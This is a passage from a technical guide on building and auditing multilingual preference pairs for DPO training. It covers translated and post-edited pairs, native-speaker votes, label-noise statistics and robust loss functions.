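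Pairs that mix languages would also explain the results. If the prompt and the chosen answer are in French and the rejected answer is in Danish, the pair rewards staying in French. If the prompt is instead in the language of the rejected answer, the pair teaches the model to prefer an answer in the wrong language. Without Italian, the average change was +0.7 points when the prompt matched the chosen answer's language, −1.3 with random prompts and −2.2 when it matched the rejected answer's language. Italian rose by 7.3 points in that last case, which is hard to believe and another reason to distrust its three datasets. A developer can avoid this problem by keeping both answers in the language of the prompt.

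When trained on aya-3B's answers, EuroLLM-9B still beat its base in 8 of 14 settings, compared with 10 when trained on its own. Aya-3B's answers also led to a surprisingly large gain in Danish, but nearly all of it came from the same word-sense test, where the score rose from 45% to 56%.

The last test compared pairs built in advance with online DPO. On the Danish datasets, training on the prebuilt pairs gained about 0.6 points by step 200 and kept that gain, while online DPO stayed within 0.2 points of the base model. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the policy learns to exploit the reward model's biases when it trains against live scores. This is a real danger, but it would more naturally lower benchmark scores than leave them flat. The online run also had only 16 answers per prompt instead of 64, and Zhang and colleagues call the result only suggestive. RLOO, another online method, did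 better than DPO in the experiment by Dang and colleagues.

### A production recipe with four samples

Few developers have the compute to sample 64 answers per prompt. *LLM-jp-4* (Liu, Kawahara and colleagues, 2026) describes two open Japanese models built using four sampled answers per prompt. One model has 8 billion parameters and the other 32 billion, of which about 4 billion are active at a time. Both write out their reasoning before the final answer.

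The prompts came mostly from the models' own supervised training data, in Japanese and English. Each model answered every prompt four times at a temperature of 1.0. The judge, OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b, scored helpfulness from 1 to 10. For prompts about safety, it used different instructions and a scale from 1 to 5.

The highest-scoring answer became the chosen one and the lowest-scoring the rejected one, provided the best score was above 6 and at least 2 points higher than the lowest. For safety prompts, these thresholds were 3 and 1. Whole-number scores often tie, so the recipe picked one of the tied top answers at random and up to two of the tied bottom ones.

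| Four scores | Pairs |
|---|---|
| 9, 7, 7, 4 | One: the 9 over the 4 |
| 8, 8, 5, 5 | Up to two: one of the 8s over each 5 |
| 9, 9, 8, 8 | None, because the gap is 1 |
| 6, 4, 3, 2 | None, because the best answer is not above 6 |

These conditions can discard a prompt when all its answers are equally good or equally bad. CROCO's rule adjusts to the spread of the scores, so it produces a pair even when that is true of all 64 answers. However, fixed limits depend on how strictly the judge marks each language. If a judge gave German answers two points less than Japanese ones of the same quality, the limits would exclude many good German pairs. Anyone who uses the recipe for a new language should first look at the distribution of scores and set the limits to suit it.

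Finally, Liu and colleagues dropped every pair in which one answer had more than 1.5 times as many tokens as the other. This removes extreme cases but doesn't balance the lengths. If the chosen answer were 1.4 times as long in every pair, all the pairs would pass and length would predict every label. Developers can check for this kind of imbalance by counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one. If that share is far from half, they can drop pairs from the larger group until it is close.

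For reasoning models, the limit seems to apply to the final answers, and the judge was told not to mark an answer down for the length of its reasoning. But the DPO loss adds up log-probabilities over the whole response, including the reasoning. If two final answers are equally long but one follows 300 tokens of reasoning and the other 3,000, the policy can also learn from that difference.

The filters left 154,561 pairs for the smaller model and 144,131 for the larger. Just over half of the smaller model's pairs came from Japanese sources. Training used $\beta = 0.5$, compared with 0.1 in CROCO. The models scored well in Japanese, but the paper doesn't compare them with versions trained without DPO, so we can't tell how much the pairs contributed. The recipe is useful for its detail and its released data.

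It also avoids licensing problems. The team built its data using only models with open-source licences and excluded GPT, Claude and Llama models, whose terms may restrict what others can train or release with their output.

### When the author decides the label

A developer without a reliable scorer could use a strong model to write the chosen answers and a weak model to write the rejected ones. In Igbo or Tigrinya, the chosen answer will probably be the better one most of the time. But every label can then be predicted from which model wrote the answer, which confounds quality with authorship.

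*AFRILANGTUTOR* (Belay, Nahin and colleagues, 2026) built about 31,000 pairs this way for a language tutor covering ten African languages. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the chosen answers, and small Llama and Gemma models wrote the rejected ones. The tutor explains African words and grammar in English, so these are not target-language answers in the usual sense. The study is useful here because it varied which model wrote the rejected answers while keeping Gemini for the chosen ones.

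The table gives Llama-3-8B's scores on ChrF++, which measures how many short strings of characters and words an answer shares with a reference answer. Before training, the model scored 25.5.

| Author of the rejected answers | $\beta = 0.1$, 3 passes over the data | $\beta = 0.5$, 10 passes, larger batches |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 21.3 | 25.2 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 29.6 | 25.9 |

Changing only which model wrote the rejected answers made the difference between a clear loss and a clear gain with the first settings, but hardly mattered with the second. The choice of model had a similar but weaker effect after supervised training, which had raised the score to 28.5. DPO then raised the score to 30.0 when the rejected answers came from Gemma, but lowered it to 28.3 when they came from Llama-3.1-8B and to 25.5 when they came from the model being trained.

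Belay and colleagues conclude that a model's own answers make poor rejected examples because its knowledge is too limited, and that another model's errors give a clearer contrast. Another explanation is style. Llama-3-8B's answers are written in its own style, which is also close to Llama-3.1-8B's. If every rejected answer has that style, DPO makes the model's ordinary way of writing less likely, including its good sentences. If Gemma wrote the rejected answers, much of the effect is on text the model would rarely have produced anyway.

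This is consistent with the case for on-policy rejected answers. In CROCO, the model writes both the chosen and the rejected answer, so they share a style and the model can learn the difference in quality. When only the rejected answer is on-policy, the two can also differ in style, and the model may learn that difference instead.

The ChrF++ gains are hard to interpret because Gemini wrote the training answers and presumably the reference answers too, so the score partly measures how much the tutor sounds like Gemini. With GPT-5.2 as the judge, Llama's average mark rose from 58.5% to 69.9% after supervised training and DPO together. There is no mark for supervised training alone, so DPO's share of that rise is unclear. On ChrF++, supervised training accounted for most of the improvement.

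If a project needs answers from a stronger model, such as Gemini, it should sample several answers to each prompt from both that model and the policy, and pair only answers from the same model. Gemini's best answer is then paired with Gemini's worst, and the policy's best with the policy's worst. This requires a scorer to rank the answers. If no scorer is good enough, the money may be better spent on a few hundred comparisons by native speakers.

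## Using text and judgements from native speakers

If no automatic scorer is reliable enough, native speakers have to supply the preference. They can write the better text, correct a machine's text, or choose between two answers. Writing and correcting may cost nothing extra, because essays and translators' corrections of machine translations already exist. Choosing between answers usually means paying people for new work.

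### Native text against a degraded copy

In Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, the chosen answer is a translation. In *Do Large Language Models Have an English "Accent"?*, Guo, Conia and colleagues (2024) use translation to make the rejected answer instead. They take answers that people wrote in Chinese as the chosen ones, and have a language model translate each into English and back to produce the rejected one. They also tried having the model paraphrase the original, but back-translation worked slightly better, probably because it leaves more translationese.

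Here is an invented German pair, in which a person wrote the first sentence:

| | Sentence |
|---|---|
| Chosen | Letztlich muss jeder selbst wissen, was er isst. |
| Rejected | Am Ende des Tages muss jeder selbst wissen, was er isst. |

Both sentences mean that what people eat is ultimately up to them, so the two differ only in wording. If the round trip had introduced a mistake, the mistake would have been in the rejected answer, and the label would still be right.

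To remove unsuitable pairs, the researchers used BLEU, which measures how much the wording of two texts overlaps. BLEU is the geometric mean of the shares of single words and of two-, three- and four-word sequences in one text that also occur in the other, with a penalty if the first text is shorter. In the German example, the rejected sentence shares 7 of its 11 words with the chosen one, 6 of its 10 two-word sequences, 5 of its 9 three-word sequences and 4 of its 8 four-word sequences, so BLEU is 0.57. The researchers kept pairs with scores between 0.15 and 0.9. Below that range, the back-translation has probably changed the content, and above it the two texts are nearly identical. The filter can miss changes in meaning, since dropping *nicht* ("not") from a long German answer hardly affects BLEU.

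This left 10,050 training pairs of essays and 4,281 of answers to general questions. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2-7B with DPO on each set separately, at $\beta = 0.5$.

They measured naturalness over a large collection of texts, because a phrase can be fine once and odd if it appears in every answer. The first score compares how often the model and human writers use each word. If $P$ and $Q$ are the two word distributions and $M$ is their average, the score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

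$$\text{JSD}(P,Q) = \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(P\,\|\,M) + \tfrac{1}{2}D_{\text{KL}}(Q\,\|\,M)$$

$D_{\text{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. Suppose there were only two expressions, and people used *letztlich* 90% of the time and *am Ende des Tages* 10%, while a model used each half the time. With base-2 logarithms, the score would be 0.15, on a scale from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions that share no words.

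The second score compares sentence structure. A parser turns each sentence into a tree of grammatical relations, and an algorithm measures how similar two trees are by counting the structures they share. The score is the average similarity among human sentences plus the average among the model's sentences, minus twice the average between human and model sentences.

The table gives both scores in percent, and lower scores mean the text is closer to human text. The first number after each arrow is for training on pairs back-translated by Llama, and the second is for pairs back-translated by Qwen2.

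| Task and model | Words | Sentence structure |
|---|---|---|
| Essays, Llama-3.1-8B | 34.9 → 35.1 / 34.6 | 12.6 → 12.6 / 11.8 |
| Essays, Qwen2-7B | 41.5 → 40.6 / 40.6 | 22.7 → 21.5 / 22.4 |
| Questions, Llama-3.1-8B | 28.1 → 28.0 / 28.0 | 12.2 → 9.4 / 9.8 |
| Questions, Qwen2-7B | 28.1 → 27.6 / 26.9 | 12.3 → 10.8 / 11.2 |

Guo and colleagues report consistent improvements in both scores, but the evidence is much stronger for structure than for words. The scores varied by up to 5% when recomputed on random resamples of text. All eight changes in the word score are smaller than 5%, and one is in the wrong direction. The structure score fell by 9% to 23% on questions, which is hard to attribute to chance. Accuracy on CMMLU, a Chinese knowledge test, rose by 0.1 to 0.4 points, so the training did not visibly harm general ability.

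Nobody has confirmed that Chinese readers notice the difference. The researchers asked annotators to judge naturalness, but the annotators found this too hard from single answers. The human texts used for comparison also seem to come from the same collections as the chosen answers, so a model could improve its score just by learning those essay writers' habits.

Answers written by native speakers are also scarce. The team found no suitable French dataset, and the Aya collection had only 958 French examples left after they removed short answers. A developer could instead start from articles or letters by native speakers and have a model write a prompt for each one, though this is untested.

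### Corrected translations as preferences

Translation companies often have people correct machine translations before publishing them. They keep the corrected version, called a post-edit, and usually discard the original. *Post-edits Are Preferences Too* (Berger, Exel and colleagues, 2024) keeps both, using the post-edit as the chosen answer and the raw translation as the rejected one. *CAPO* also trains on post-edits. The preference label should be reliable because the editor changed the text to improve it. Asking people to rank two finished translations is less reliable. Earlier research found that annotators agreed less on such rankings than on five-point ratings.

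The post-editing data consisted of 7,000 English–German examples from Wikipedia and 9,290 English–Russian examples from Microsoft's software texts. In 57% of the Russian examples, the editor changed nothing. A pair built from such an example contains the same text twice, so its DPO margin is always zero and it gives the model no preference to learn. Anyone building pairs from post-edits should first remove the unchanged examples.

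Instead of DPO, Berger and colleagues used a related loss called IPO:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{IPO}} = \left(\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l\mid x)} - \frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2$$

DPO can always lower its loss by widening the gap between the two answers, whereas IPO aims for a fixed gap, which is 5 when $\beta = 0.1$. A fixed gap makes sense for post-edits because the post-edit is always preferred to its original, and nothing in the data would stop DPO from widening the gap.

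The table shows translation quality on XCOMET-XXL, an automatic metric, for a model called Tower-Base.

| Training | German | Russian |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.4 | 65.5 |
| Supervised, on post-edits | 96.8 | 93.3 |
| IPO | 96.9 | 72.6 |
| Supervised, then IPO | 97.3 | 93.9 |
| Supervised, then IPO with a likelihood term | 97.4 | 94.1 |

Supervised training produced most of the improvement in Russian, where the untrained model often translated its instructions instead of the text. IPO alone didn't fix this, since it can widen the gap in probability between two texts without making either likely. But supervised training also made the raw German translations more probable, because they share most of their words with the post-edits. Adding IPO counteracted this. On the German test set, the model gave the post-edit a higher probability in 58% of pairs before training, 62% after supervised training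 and 70% after both steps.

These pairs may do little for general helpfulness. Every prompt asks for a translation, and both answers say much the same thing, so the model learns about terminology, grammar and missing words, but not about which advice to give someone whose landlord won't return a deposit, or how much detail to include. Post-edits can still contain translationese, because editors fix errors and leave much of the rest alone. For a general assistant, it would be better to have editors correct the model's own German answers to German questions and use each correction as the chosen answer.

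### When post-edits go out of date

Post-edits lose value when the model improves. *StalePO* (Dhaipule, Kharbanda et al., 2026) studied this at Amazon with GPT-OSS 120B, which is newer and stronger than the systems whose output the editors had corrected. In Hindi, 55% of post-edits were closer in wording to the old system's translation, and 24% were closer to the new model's. The editors had removed errors, but the new model could already write better translations overall.

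The researchers had about 24,000 Hindi pairs, selected for improvements in style and punctuation, and 10,000 Turkish pairs that were not selected. They measured the share of translations that passed seven automatic checks, including accuracy, fluency and style. DPO lowered that share by 0.4 points in Hindi and 0.2 in Turkish, well within the variation between runs.

Their alternative, StalePO, learns from the correction without treating the post-edit as a model to copy:

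$$\mathcal{L} = \sigma(\tilde r_w) - \sigma(\tilde r_w-\tilde r_l) + \lambda\max\!\left(0,\;\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_b\mid x)}{\pi_\theta(y_b\mid x)}\right)$$

The rewards $\tilde r_w$ and $\tilde r_l$ are implicit rewards with an added term for how far the policy has moved at each token. The translation $y_b$ is the new model's own output from before training. At first, the loss lowers the probability of only the old raw translation. Once a gap has opened, it also starts to lower the probability of the post-edit, while the last term keeps $y_b$ from becoming less likely.

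StalePO raised the share of translations that passed every check by 14.9 points in Hindi and 4.6 in Turkish. Professional translators found a similar gain in Hindi (13.8 points), mostly in fluency and style, though slightly fewer translations passed their accuracy check. COMET, an automatic metric that compares a translation with the post-edit, fell from 83.6 to 82.9 in the same experiment. Berger and colleagues used only automatic metrics, some from the same family as COMET, so their gains also need checking by people.

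StalePO suits a company with a large archive of old corrections. A developer starting from nothing should have editors correct the current model's answers. Dhaipule and colleagues, considering a service with millions of segments a month, call fresh post-edits for every new model prohibitively expensive, but a few thousand corrected answers would cost far less.

### Votes from native speakers

People can vote on answers from any model to anything they might ask an assistant. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes one of the largest open collections of such votes, with 40,476 comparisons, of which 8,063 are in 13 languages other than English. The prompts come from conversations that users had shared, and two different models from a pool of 17 answered each one.

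The languages are unevenly represented. Chinese makes up 30% of the multilingual part, or about 2,400 comparisons. Korean, French and Spanish have about 800 each, while Vietnamese, Dutch, Polish and Indonesian have fewer than 200 each. All 13 languages are widely used, and the collection has no comparisons in Swahili or Bengali.

Three to five fluent speakers compared each pair of answers on a scale from −3 (the first is much better) to 3 (the second is much better), and explained their choice in a sentence or two. They were instructed to mark down answers in the wrong language. Their weighted Cohen's kappa was 0.857, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance. The weighting counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones.

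That figure overstates how much people agreed, because Wang and colleagues had already removed votes that disagreed. They kept the three votes closest to each other and dropped the pair if even those were more than 2 apart. If five people vote 2, 2, 1, −1 and −3, the filter keeps 2, 2 and 1, which average 1.7, so the second answer counts as clearly better. The average of all five votes is 0.2, close to a tie. The final label doesn't show that two of the five people preferred the first answer.

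The collection is better suited to training a reward model than to direct use in DPO, since its answers come from models that were popular in 2024 and are off-policy for any current one. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on only the multilingual votes and another on the English votes. Answer length affected the model trained on multilingual votes much less. Its accuracy fell by 6.4 points when the wrong answer in a test pair was long instead of short, compared with 24.8 points for the English-trained model. But when they used each reward model to train Llama-3.3-70B, the English-trained one led to a far higher score on Arena Hard, a set of difficult user prompts (87.0 against 69.8, from a start of 62.4). The English votes also came from a different company's annotators, and some of their prompts came from a different source, so language may not explain either difference.

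These tests were mainly in English, and the study didn't compare human votes with translated or machine-labelled pairs. The closest comparison is still *CARE*'s with translated pairs, but *CARE* varied the questions as well as the raters, so the benefit of the human ratings alone is unknown.

### Models and judges that prefer translated text

Human votes matter most for naturalness, which automatic scorers often misjudge. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* shows this on 600 subtitle sentences. The annotators picked sentences that OPUS-MT, a small translation model, had translated unnaturally, and a native speaker wrote a better version of each. OPUS-MT turned "Poor little thing" into *Stackars lilla sak*, although *sak* applies only to objects. The annotator suggested *Din stackare*.

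The researchers then checked which version each of 16 language models assigned a higher probability per token. A model with a good grasp of Swedish should favour the human version almost every time. Without the English sentence in the prompt, the models did so in 46% to 58% of cases, and nine of the 16 were below 50%. Most of these results are too close to 50% to show a preference either way. With the English sentence as the only context in the prompt, all 16 favoured the machine translation, and the human version had the higher probability in only 32% to 49% of cases.

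The models also picked GPT-5's translations over the human ones in most cases. This is weaker evidence of bias, because the annotators considered GPT-5's version at least as good in nearly half of the examples.

Training on more native text seems to help. Without the English source, a version of Llama-3-8B trained further on Scandinavian text preferred the human sentence to OPUS-MT's 57% of the time, compared with 48% for the original model. The three best models usually detected missing words, but were much worse at detecting literal translations when given the English source.

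Automatic ranking should score naturalness separately, using only the target-language text. MAPO and CM-Align rank answers by their agreement with an English answer, so they are likely to favour literal wording. An English version of the question may still help a scorer judge content, as it did for the implicit reward.

Judge models that compare two answers have a bias similar to the one the Swedish experiment found by measuring probabilities. Zhang and colleagues found this bias in tests of machine-translated text in 30 languages. Two features predicted which text a judge would prefer: how closely the text's internal representation matched that of the English version, and how predictable the text was. Machine translation tends to score high on both. This is a correlation, and the researchers say the bias is hard to trace to particular training data.

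A judge with a poor sense of style does less damage if it chooses only between the model's own answers, since neither is a translation. This is consistent with Samuel and colleagues' finding that a model was fluent after on-policy training in Norwegian. But if the model's answers already contain translationese, a biased judge could still make it more common.

### Making a small number of votes count

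If each native speaker picks the better answer 75% of the time, independently of the others, a single vote mislabels 25% of pairs, a majority of three mislabels 16%, and a majority of five mislabels 10%. With 3,000 votes, a developer can label 3,000 pairs once or 1,000 pairs three times. Correct labels outnumber wrong ones by 1,500 in the first case and by about 690 in the second, so collecting one vote each on more pairs is usually better for training. Test pairs need three or more votes each, because errors in their labels distort every later comparison.

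More votes don't help when the annotators share a preference that other speakers don't. A computer is an *ordenador* in Spain but a *computadora* in Mexico, so if all the annotators are from Madrid, the model may learn to avoid the word most Mexican users expect. HelpSteer3-Preference has a similar problem in Chinese because it did not separate Simplified from Traditional characters when selecting prompts. Developers should recruit from the regions they intend to serve and record where each annotator comes from, so they can tell regional differences from careless votes.

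With only two or three annotators, one person's taste can shape the whole set. Two native-speaking students created and revised the Swedish dataset, which is reasonable for 600 sentences with written explanations but risky for thousands of training pairs. It is worth giving every annotator the same 50 pairs at the start and discussing the disagreements. Better instructions will help if people disagree because the instructions are unclear. If they disagree because both answers are good, the team should record the pair as a tie and leave it out of training.

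## Auditing, filtering and training on noisy pairs

Most projects can't afford to have native speakers vote on a whole training set, but a few hundred votes are enough to check a machine-labelled one. Simple automatic checks should come first, so that people don't spend time on pairs a short program could have removed.

### The audit, from cheap checks to expensive ones

Each check should count faults separately in the chosen and the rejected answers. If 5% of the answers on each side are cut off, some pairs are wasted. If 10% of the rejected answers but none of the chosen ones are cut off, the model also learns from that difference.

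Start by running a language detector over both answers.

| Chosen answer | Rejected answer | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|
| Target language | Target language | Whatever else separates the two answers |
| Target language | Another language | Mainly to stay in the user's language |
| Another language | Target language | To leave the user's language |
| Another language | Another language | Little that is useful in the target language |

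Language detectors are unreliable on short answers, on answers that are mostly code, and on closely related languages such as Danish and Norwegian. Some flagged pairs will also be fine, for example because the prompt asked for a menu in English. A person should check a sample of the flagged pairs before a program deletes any.

The next check is for truncated answers, which stop at the sampling limit or end without closing punctuation. Thai writers don't normally use full stops, so in Thai only the sampling limit is a good test. Truncation does the most harm in chosen answers, because it can teach the model to stop mid-sentence. The same pass can count lists, headings and stock openings. If the chosen answers are translations, some may begin with *Hier ist die Übersetzung:* ("Here is the translation:"), which answers written directly in German would rarely do.

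Counting how often the chosen answer is the longer one is useful even after a cap like LLM-jp-4's has removed the extreme cases. If chosen answers tend to be longer, the blind comparison described below can show whether they are better. If native speakers confirm 70% of the labels when the chosen answer is shorter but only 50% when it is longer, the scorer has probably been giving credit for length alone.

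The next step is to remove duplicates and near-ties. One of the two sample pairs printed in *CAPO* is an unedited translation, with the same German sentence as both the chosen and the rejected answer. Another German pair from the same paper is worth keeping, even though its answers differ in only one word. The chosen answer translates "turncoat" as *Verräter*, while the rejected one leaves *Turncoat* in English. A program can safely delete exact copies, but it should filter other pairs by the gap between the answers' scores, not by how many words they share.

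The fifth check is a blind comparison on a random sample from each language. Native speakers see the two answers in random order, without the labels, and may call a tie. It helps to ask separately which answer is more useful and which sounds more natural. If a judge model does this instead, it should be a different model from the one that ranked the pairs, and it should see every pair twice with the order swapped. If it picks the first answer both times, it is responding to position, and the pair counts as a tie. If the labels match the judgments only about 50% of the time, they carry almost no information about quality. A rate well below 50% usually points to a bug, such as a script that sorted the scores in the wrong order.

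A simple classifier can test whether surface features alone, such as length, number of list items, punctuation and counts of common phrases, distinguish chosen from rejected answers. For each pair, the auditor subtracts one answer's features from the other's, in random order. A logistic regression then predicts from these differences which answer was chosen. If it is right about half the time on held-out prompts, there is no easy surface cue. If it is right 95% of the time in a set where native speakers confirm only 60% of the labels, a model trained with DPO can fit most of the labels without learning anything about quality. The largest weights show which features are responsible, and dropping pairs until each feature favours the chosen answer about half the time removes most of the problem.

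A high score can reflect a real difference in quality, as when the prompts ask for numbered steps and only the chosen answers have them. The set may still have problems if the score is low, because a language model can pick up subtler cues than phrase counts.

### How many pairs to check

With $n$ independently sampled pairs and an observed accuracy $\hat q$, the usual 95% interval is

$$\hat q \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat q(1-\hat q)}{n}}$$

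In Language Imbalance Driven Rewarding, GPT-4 agreed with 57% of the Spanish labels and 79% of the Japanese ones, based on 100 pairs per language. The 95% confidence interval for Japanese is about 71% to 87%, so those labels were clearly better than chance. The interval for Spanish is about 47% to 67%, which includes the 50% expected by chance.

If the observed accuracy were exactly 57%, the interval would exclude 0.5 with 193 or more pairs. But 193 is too few to plan for, because a sample of that size from a set whose true accuracy is 57% will come out below 57% about half the time, and the interval will then include 0.5. With about 400 pairs, the chance that the interval excludes 0.5 rises to 80%.

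A 50% baseline is right only when every pair has a winner, so ties affect how accuracy should be read. If the judge confirmed 57 of the 100 Spanish labels, reversed 23 and called 20 ties, it confirmed 71% of the 80 pairs it decided. The interval is about 61% to 81%, which excludes the 50% baseline. A report of pair accuracy should therefore give all three counts.

The judge's own mistakes pull the figure towards 50%. If the judge is right about a share $a$ of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to the label errors, the true share of correct labels is

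$$q = \frac{\hat q-(1-a)}{2a-1}$$

With $a=0.85$, an observed accuracy of 57% corresponds to a true accuracy of 60%, and an observed 79% corresponds to 91%. The correction fails if the judge and the scorer share a bias, such as a bias toward translated text, because they then make errors on the same pairs and the observed accuracy is too high.

### What wrong labels do to DPO

Suppose a share $q$ of the labels is correct and the errors are independent of everything else about the pairs. At the start of training, the average gradient towards the better answer is then $2q-1$ times its value with perfect labels, or 0.14 times at 57% accuracy and 0.58 times at 79%.

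As training goes on, the wrong labels also limit how far the model should go. If $m$ is the margin in favour of the better answer, the average loss is

$$-q\log\sigma(m)-(1-q)\log\sigma(-m)$$

The expected loss is lowest when $\sigma(m)=q$, or $m=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, where $m$ is the margin and $q$ is the label accuracy. The best-fitting margin is about 0.28 for an accuracy of 57% and 1.32 for 79%. With $\beta=0.1$, the changes in log-probability for the better and worse answers then differ by 2.8 and 13.2, respectively. With perfect labels, the loss would keep falling as the margin grew.

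These margins describe the general patterns the model learns, such as that a complete answer beats a partial one. The model can get below the calculated loss by memorising individual pairs, including mislabelled ones, especially if it sees them repeatedly. One pass is therefore safer for noisy pairs. *ROPO* (2024) reports that when 20% or 40% of the labels were flipped, DPO generally did worse after a second or third pass than after the first.

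More data helps against random errors. If each correct label counts as +1 and each wrong one as −1, labels with 57% accuracy add up to 14 on average over 100 pairs. The standard deviation is about 10, so the total can easily be negative. Over 10,000 pairs, the labels add up to 1,400 on average, with a standard deviation of only 99.

Collecting more pairs in the same way can't fix a confound, because the confound also stands out more from the noise as the set grows. Suppose the chosen answer has more bullet points than the rejected one in 55% of pairs and fewer in the other 45%. In 100 pairs, that is a surplus of 10, which is lost in the noise. In 10,000 pairs, the surplus is 1,000, about ten standard deviations, and the model can learn to prefer bullet points almost as reliably as it learns to prefer quality. If every chosen answer carries traces of translation, the model can learn to prefer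 those even from a small set.

In *Provably Robust DPO*, Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024) estimated that training on pairs with random label errors takes about $1/(2q-1)^2$ times as many pairs as training on clean ones, where $q$ is the fraction labelled correctly. The estimate relies on simplifying assumptions and a loss that corrects for a known error rate. Training takes about three times as many pairs at 79% accuracy and 51 times as many at 57%, so 10,000 pairs at 57% are worth about 200 clean ones. Raising accuracy from 57% to 64% helps as much as collecting four times as many pairs, so an hour spent improving the scorer or translator often helps more than another night of sampling.

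### Dropping doubtful pairs

Filtering trades quantity for accuracy. By the formula above, 1,000 pairs labeled with 66% accuracy, roughly that of the implicit reward's labels, are worth about 100 clean pairs. If the half with the smallest score gaps is only 55% accurate and the other half is 77% accurate, dropping the first half leaves 500 pairs worth about 146 clean ones. If the errors are spread evenly, dropping half the pairs leaves 500 worth only about 51.

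Experiments on English data agree. In *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models* (2024), keeping only high-confidence pairs didn't reduce the error rate when the errors were purely random. It helped when errors were more common among uncertain pairs, even at a threshold that removed over half the data. A threshold of 0.99 removed so much data that results got worse in every setting. Real errors tend to cluster among answers of similar quality, so a moderate filter is a good default.

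*CONGRAD* (Li, Vu and colleagues, 2026) tested such filters in ten languages. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-2-2B wrote four answers to each of 1,000 prompts, 100 per language, and scored their own answers from 0 to 5 using instructions in English. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers to each prompt formed a pair. The study therefore also tests self-judging, with the models scoring answers one at a time instead of choosing between two.

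Their own filter, ConGrad, looks for pairs that help one language at the expense of others. During each round of DPO, it keeps a running average of the gradient for every language, which is the direction in which that language's pairs move the weights. Two languages conflict if their gradients $g$ and $G'$ have a negative dot product. ConGrad then removes the conflicting part:

$$g \leftarrow g-\frac{g\cdot G'}{\lVert G'\rVert^2}\,G'$$

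In a model with only two weights, the Spanish gradient might be (3, 1) and the Chinese one (−1, 2). Their dot product is −1. After the correction they become (2.8, 1.4) and (−0.7, 2.1), and their sum, (2.1, 3.5), is the shared direction. In the next round, ConGrad computes the gradient of each new pair and keeps the half in each language whose gradients align best with the shared direction. It would probably keep a pair with gradient (1, 1), which has a cosine similarity of 0.97 with that direction, and drop one with gradient (−2, 1), which has a similarity of −0.08.

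The table shows how often GPT-4o preferred Llama's answers after five rounds to those of the untrained model.

| Pairs used in each round after the first | Average win rate |
|---|---|
| All | 66.5% |
| A random half | 66.3% |
| The half with the largest length gaps | 67.0% |
| The half with the widest score gaps | 70.6% |
| The half ConGrad ranks highest | 73.2% |
| The half ConGrad ranks lowest | 64.3% |

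Dropping half the pairs at random barely hurt performance, and keeping those with the widest score gaps gained 4 points without computing any gradients. ConGrad's further gain of 2.6 points is less certain, because a single round can easily change the result by that much. With Gemma, its win rate fell from a peak of 69.2% in the fourth round to 66.4% in the fifth. ConGrad adds only about a tenth to training time.

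ConGrad filters out pairs whose gradients conflict with those from other languages, but these pairs can be correctly labeled. One of its lowest-ranked pairs was a Chinese one about a special dinner, in which the chosen answer described a family reunion with dumplings and the rejected one a fantasy banquet with roast beef. It also ranked an English pair low because the chosen ice-cream slogan relied on a pun. Both labels look right. A developer who paid native speakers for pairs about local customs should not run those pairs through this filter. ConGrad may also miss a confound that occurs in every language. If longer answers are preferred in all of them, the gradients probably agree, so ConGrad would not filter those pairs out.

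### Losses that assume an error rate

Instead of dropping pairs, a developer can keep them all and tell the loss how many labels to expect to be wrong. Write $\mathcal{L}$ for the DPO loss on a pair as labelled, $\mathcal{L}'$ for the loss with the labels swapped, and $\varepsilon$ for the assumed error rate. Conservative DPO (cDPO) and robust DPO (rDPO), which Chowdhury and colleagues introduced, combine the two in opposite ways:

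$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cDPO}}=(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}+\varepsilon\mathcal{L}' \qquad\qquad \mathcal{L}_{\text{rDPO}}=\frac{(1-\varepsilon)\mathcal{L}-\varepsilon\mathcal{L}'}{1-2\varepsilon}$$

cDPO lowers the weight of every pair by $\varepsilon$, and rDPO raises it by $\varepsilon/(1-2\varepsilon)$. The table shows the weights for $\varepsilon=0.2$ once the policy favours the better answer by a margin of 1.0.

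| Loss | Weight of a correctly labelled pair | Weight of a mislabelled pair | Average push towards the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.27 | 0.73 | 0.07 |
| cDPO | 0.07 | 0.53 | −0.05 |
| rDPO | 0.60 | 1.06 | 0.27 |

The last column assumes that 20% of the labels are wrong. rDPO gives mislabelled pairs more weight than DPO does, but it also raises the weight of the correct pairs, which are four times as numerous. The average is 0.27, exactly what DPO would give with clean labels. cDPO is already pulling the margin back. Its best-fitting margin is 0.75, against 1.39 for DPO, because the wrong labels already lower the margin and cDPO lowers it further.

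In the original rDPO experiments, Chowdhury and colleagues trained GPT-2 Large on 10,000 pairs, with 40% of the labels flipped, to write positive film reviews. After 1,000 steps, the average score for positive sentiment was 0.99 with rDPO, 0.88 with DPO and 0.83 with cDPO.

Results in later tests have been less favorable. In *On Symmetric Losses for Robust Policy Optimization with Noisy Preferences*, Nishimori, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on 20,000 English UltraFeedback pairs and gave rDPO the true share of flipped labels. The table shows win rates against reference answers, as judged by GPT-4o-mini.

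| Loss | No labels flipped | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 60.3% | 58.3% | 55.5% |
| cDPO | 60.2% | 56.8% | 54.4% |
| rDPO | 60.4% | 58.1% | 55.2% |
| ROPO's loss | 62.9% | 62.9% | 58.4% |
| Sigmoid loss | 63.3% | 63.5% | 60.7% |

rDPO did no better than plain DPO at any error rate. The best results came from the sigmoid loss, which replaces $-\log\sigma(m)$ with $\sigma(-m)$. For this loss, the values for a pair and its swapped copy always add up to 1. If a share $\varepsilon$ of the labels is wrong at random, the average loss is $(1-2\varepsilon)$ times the clean loss, plus $\varepsilon$. Neither change moves the lowest point as long as $\varepsilon$ is below one half, so the developer doesn't need to know the error rate.

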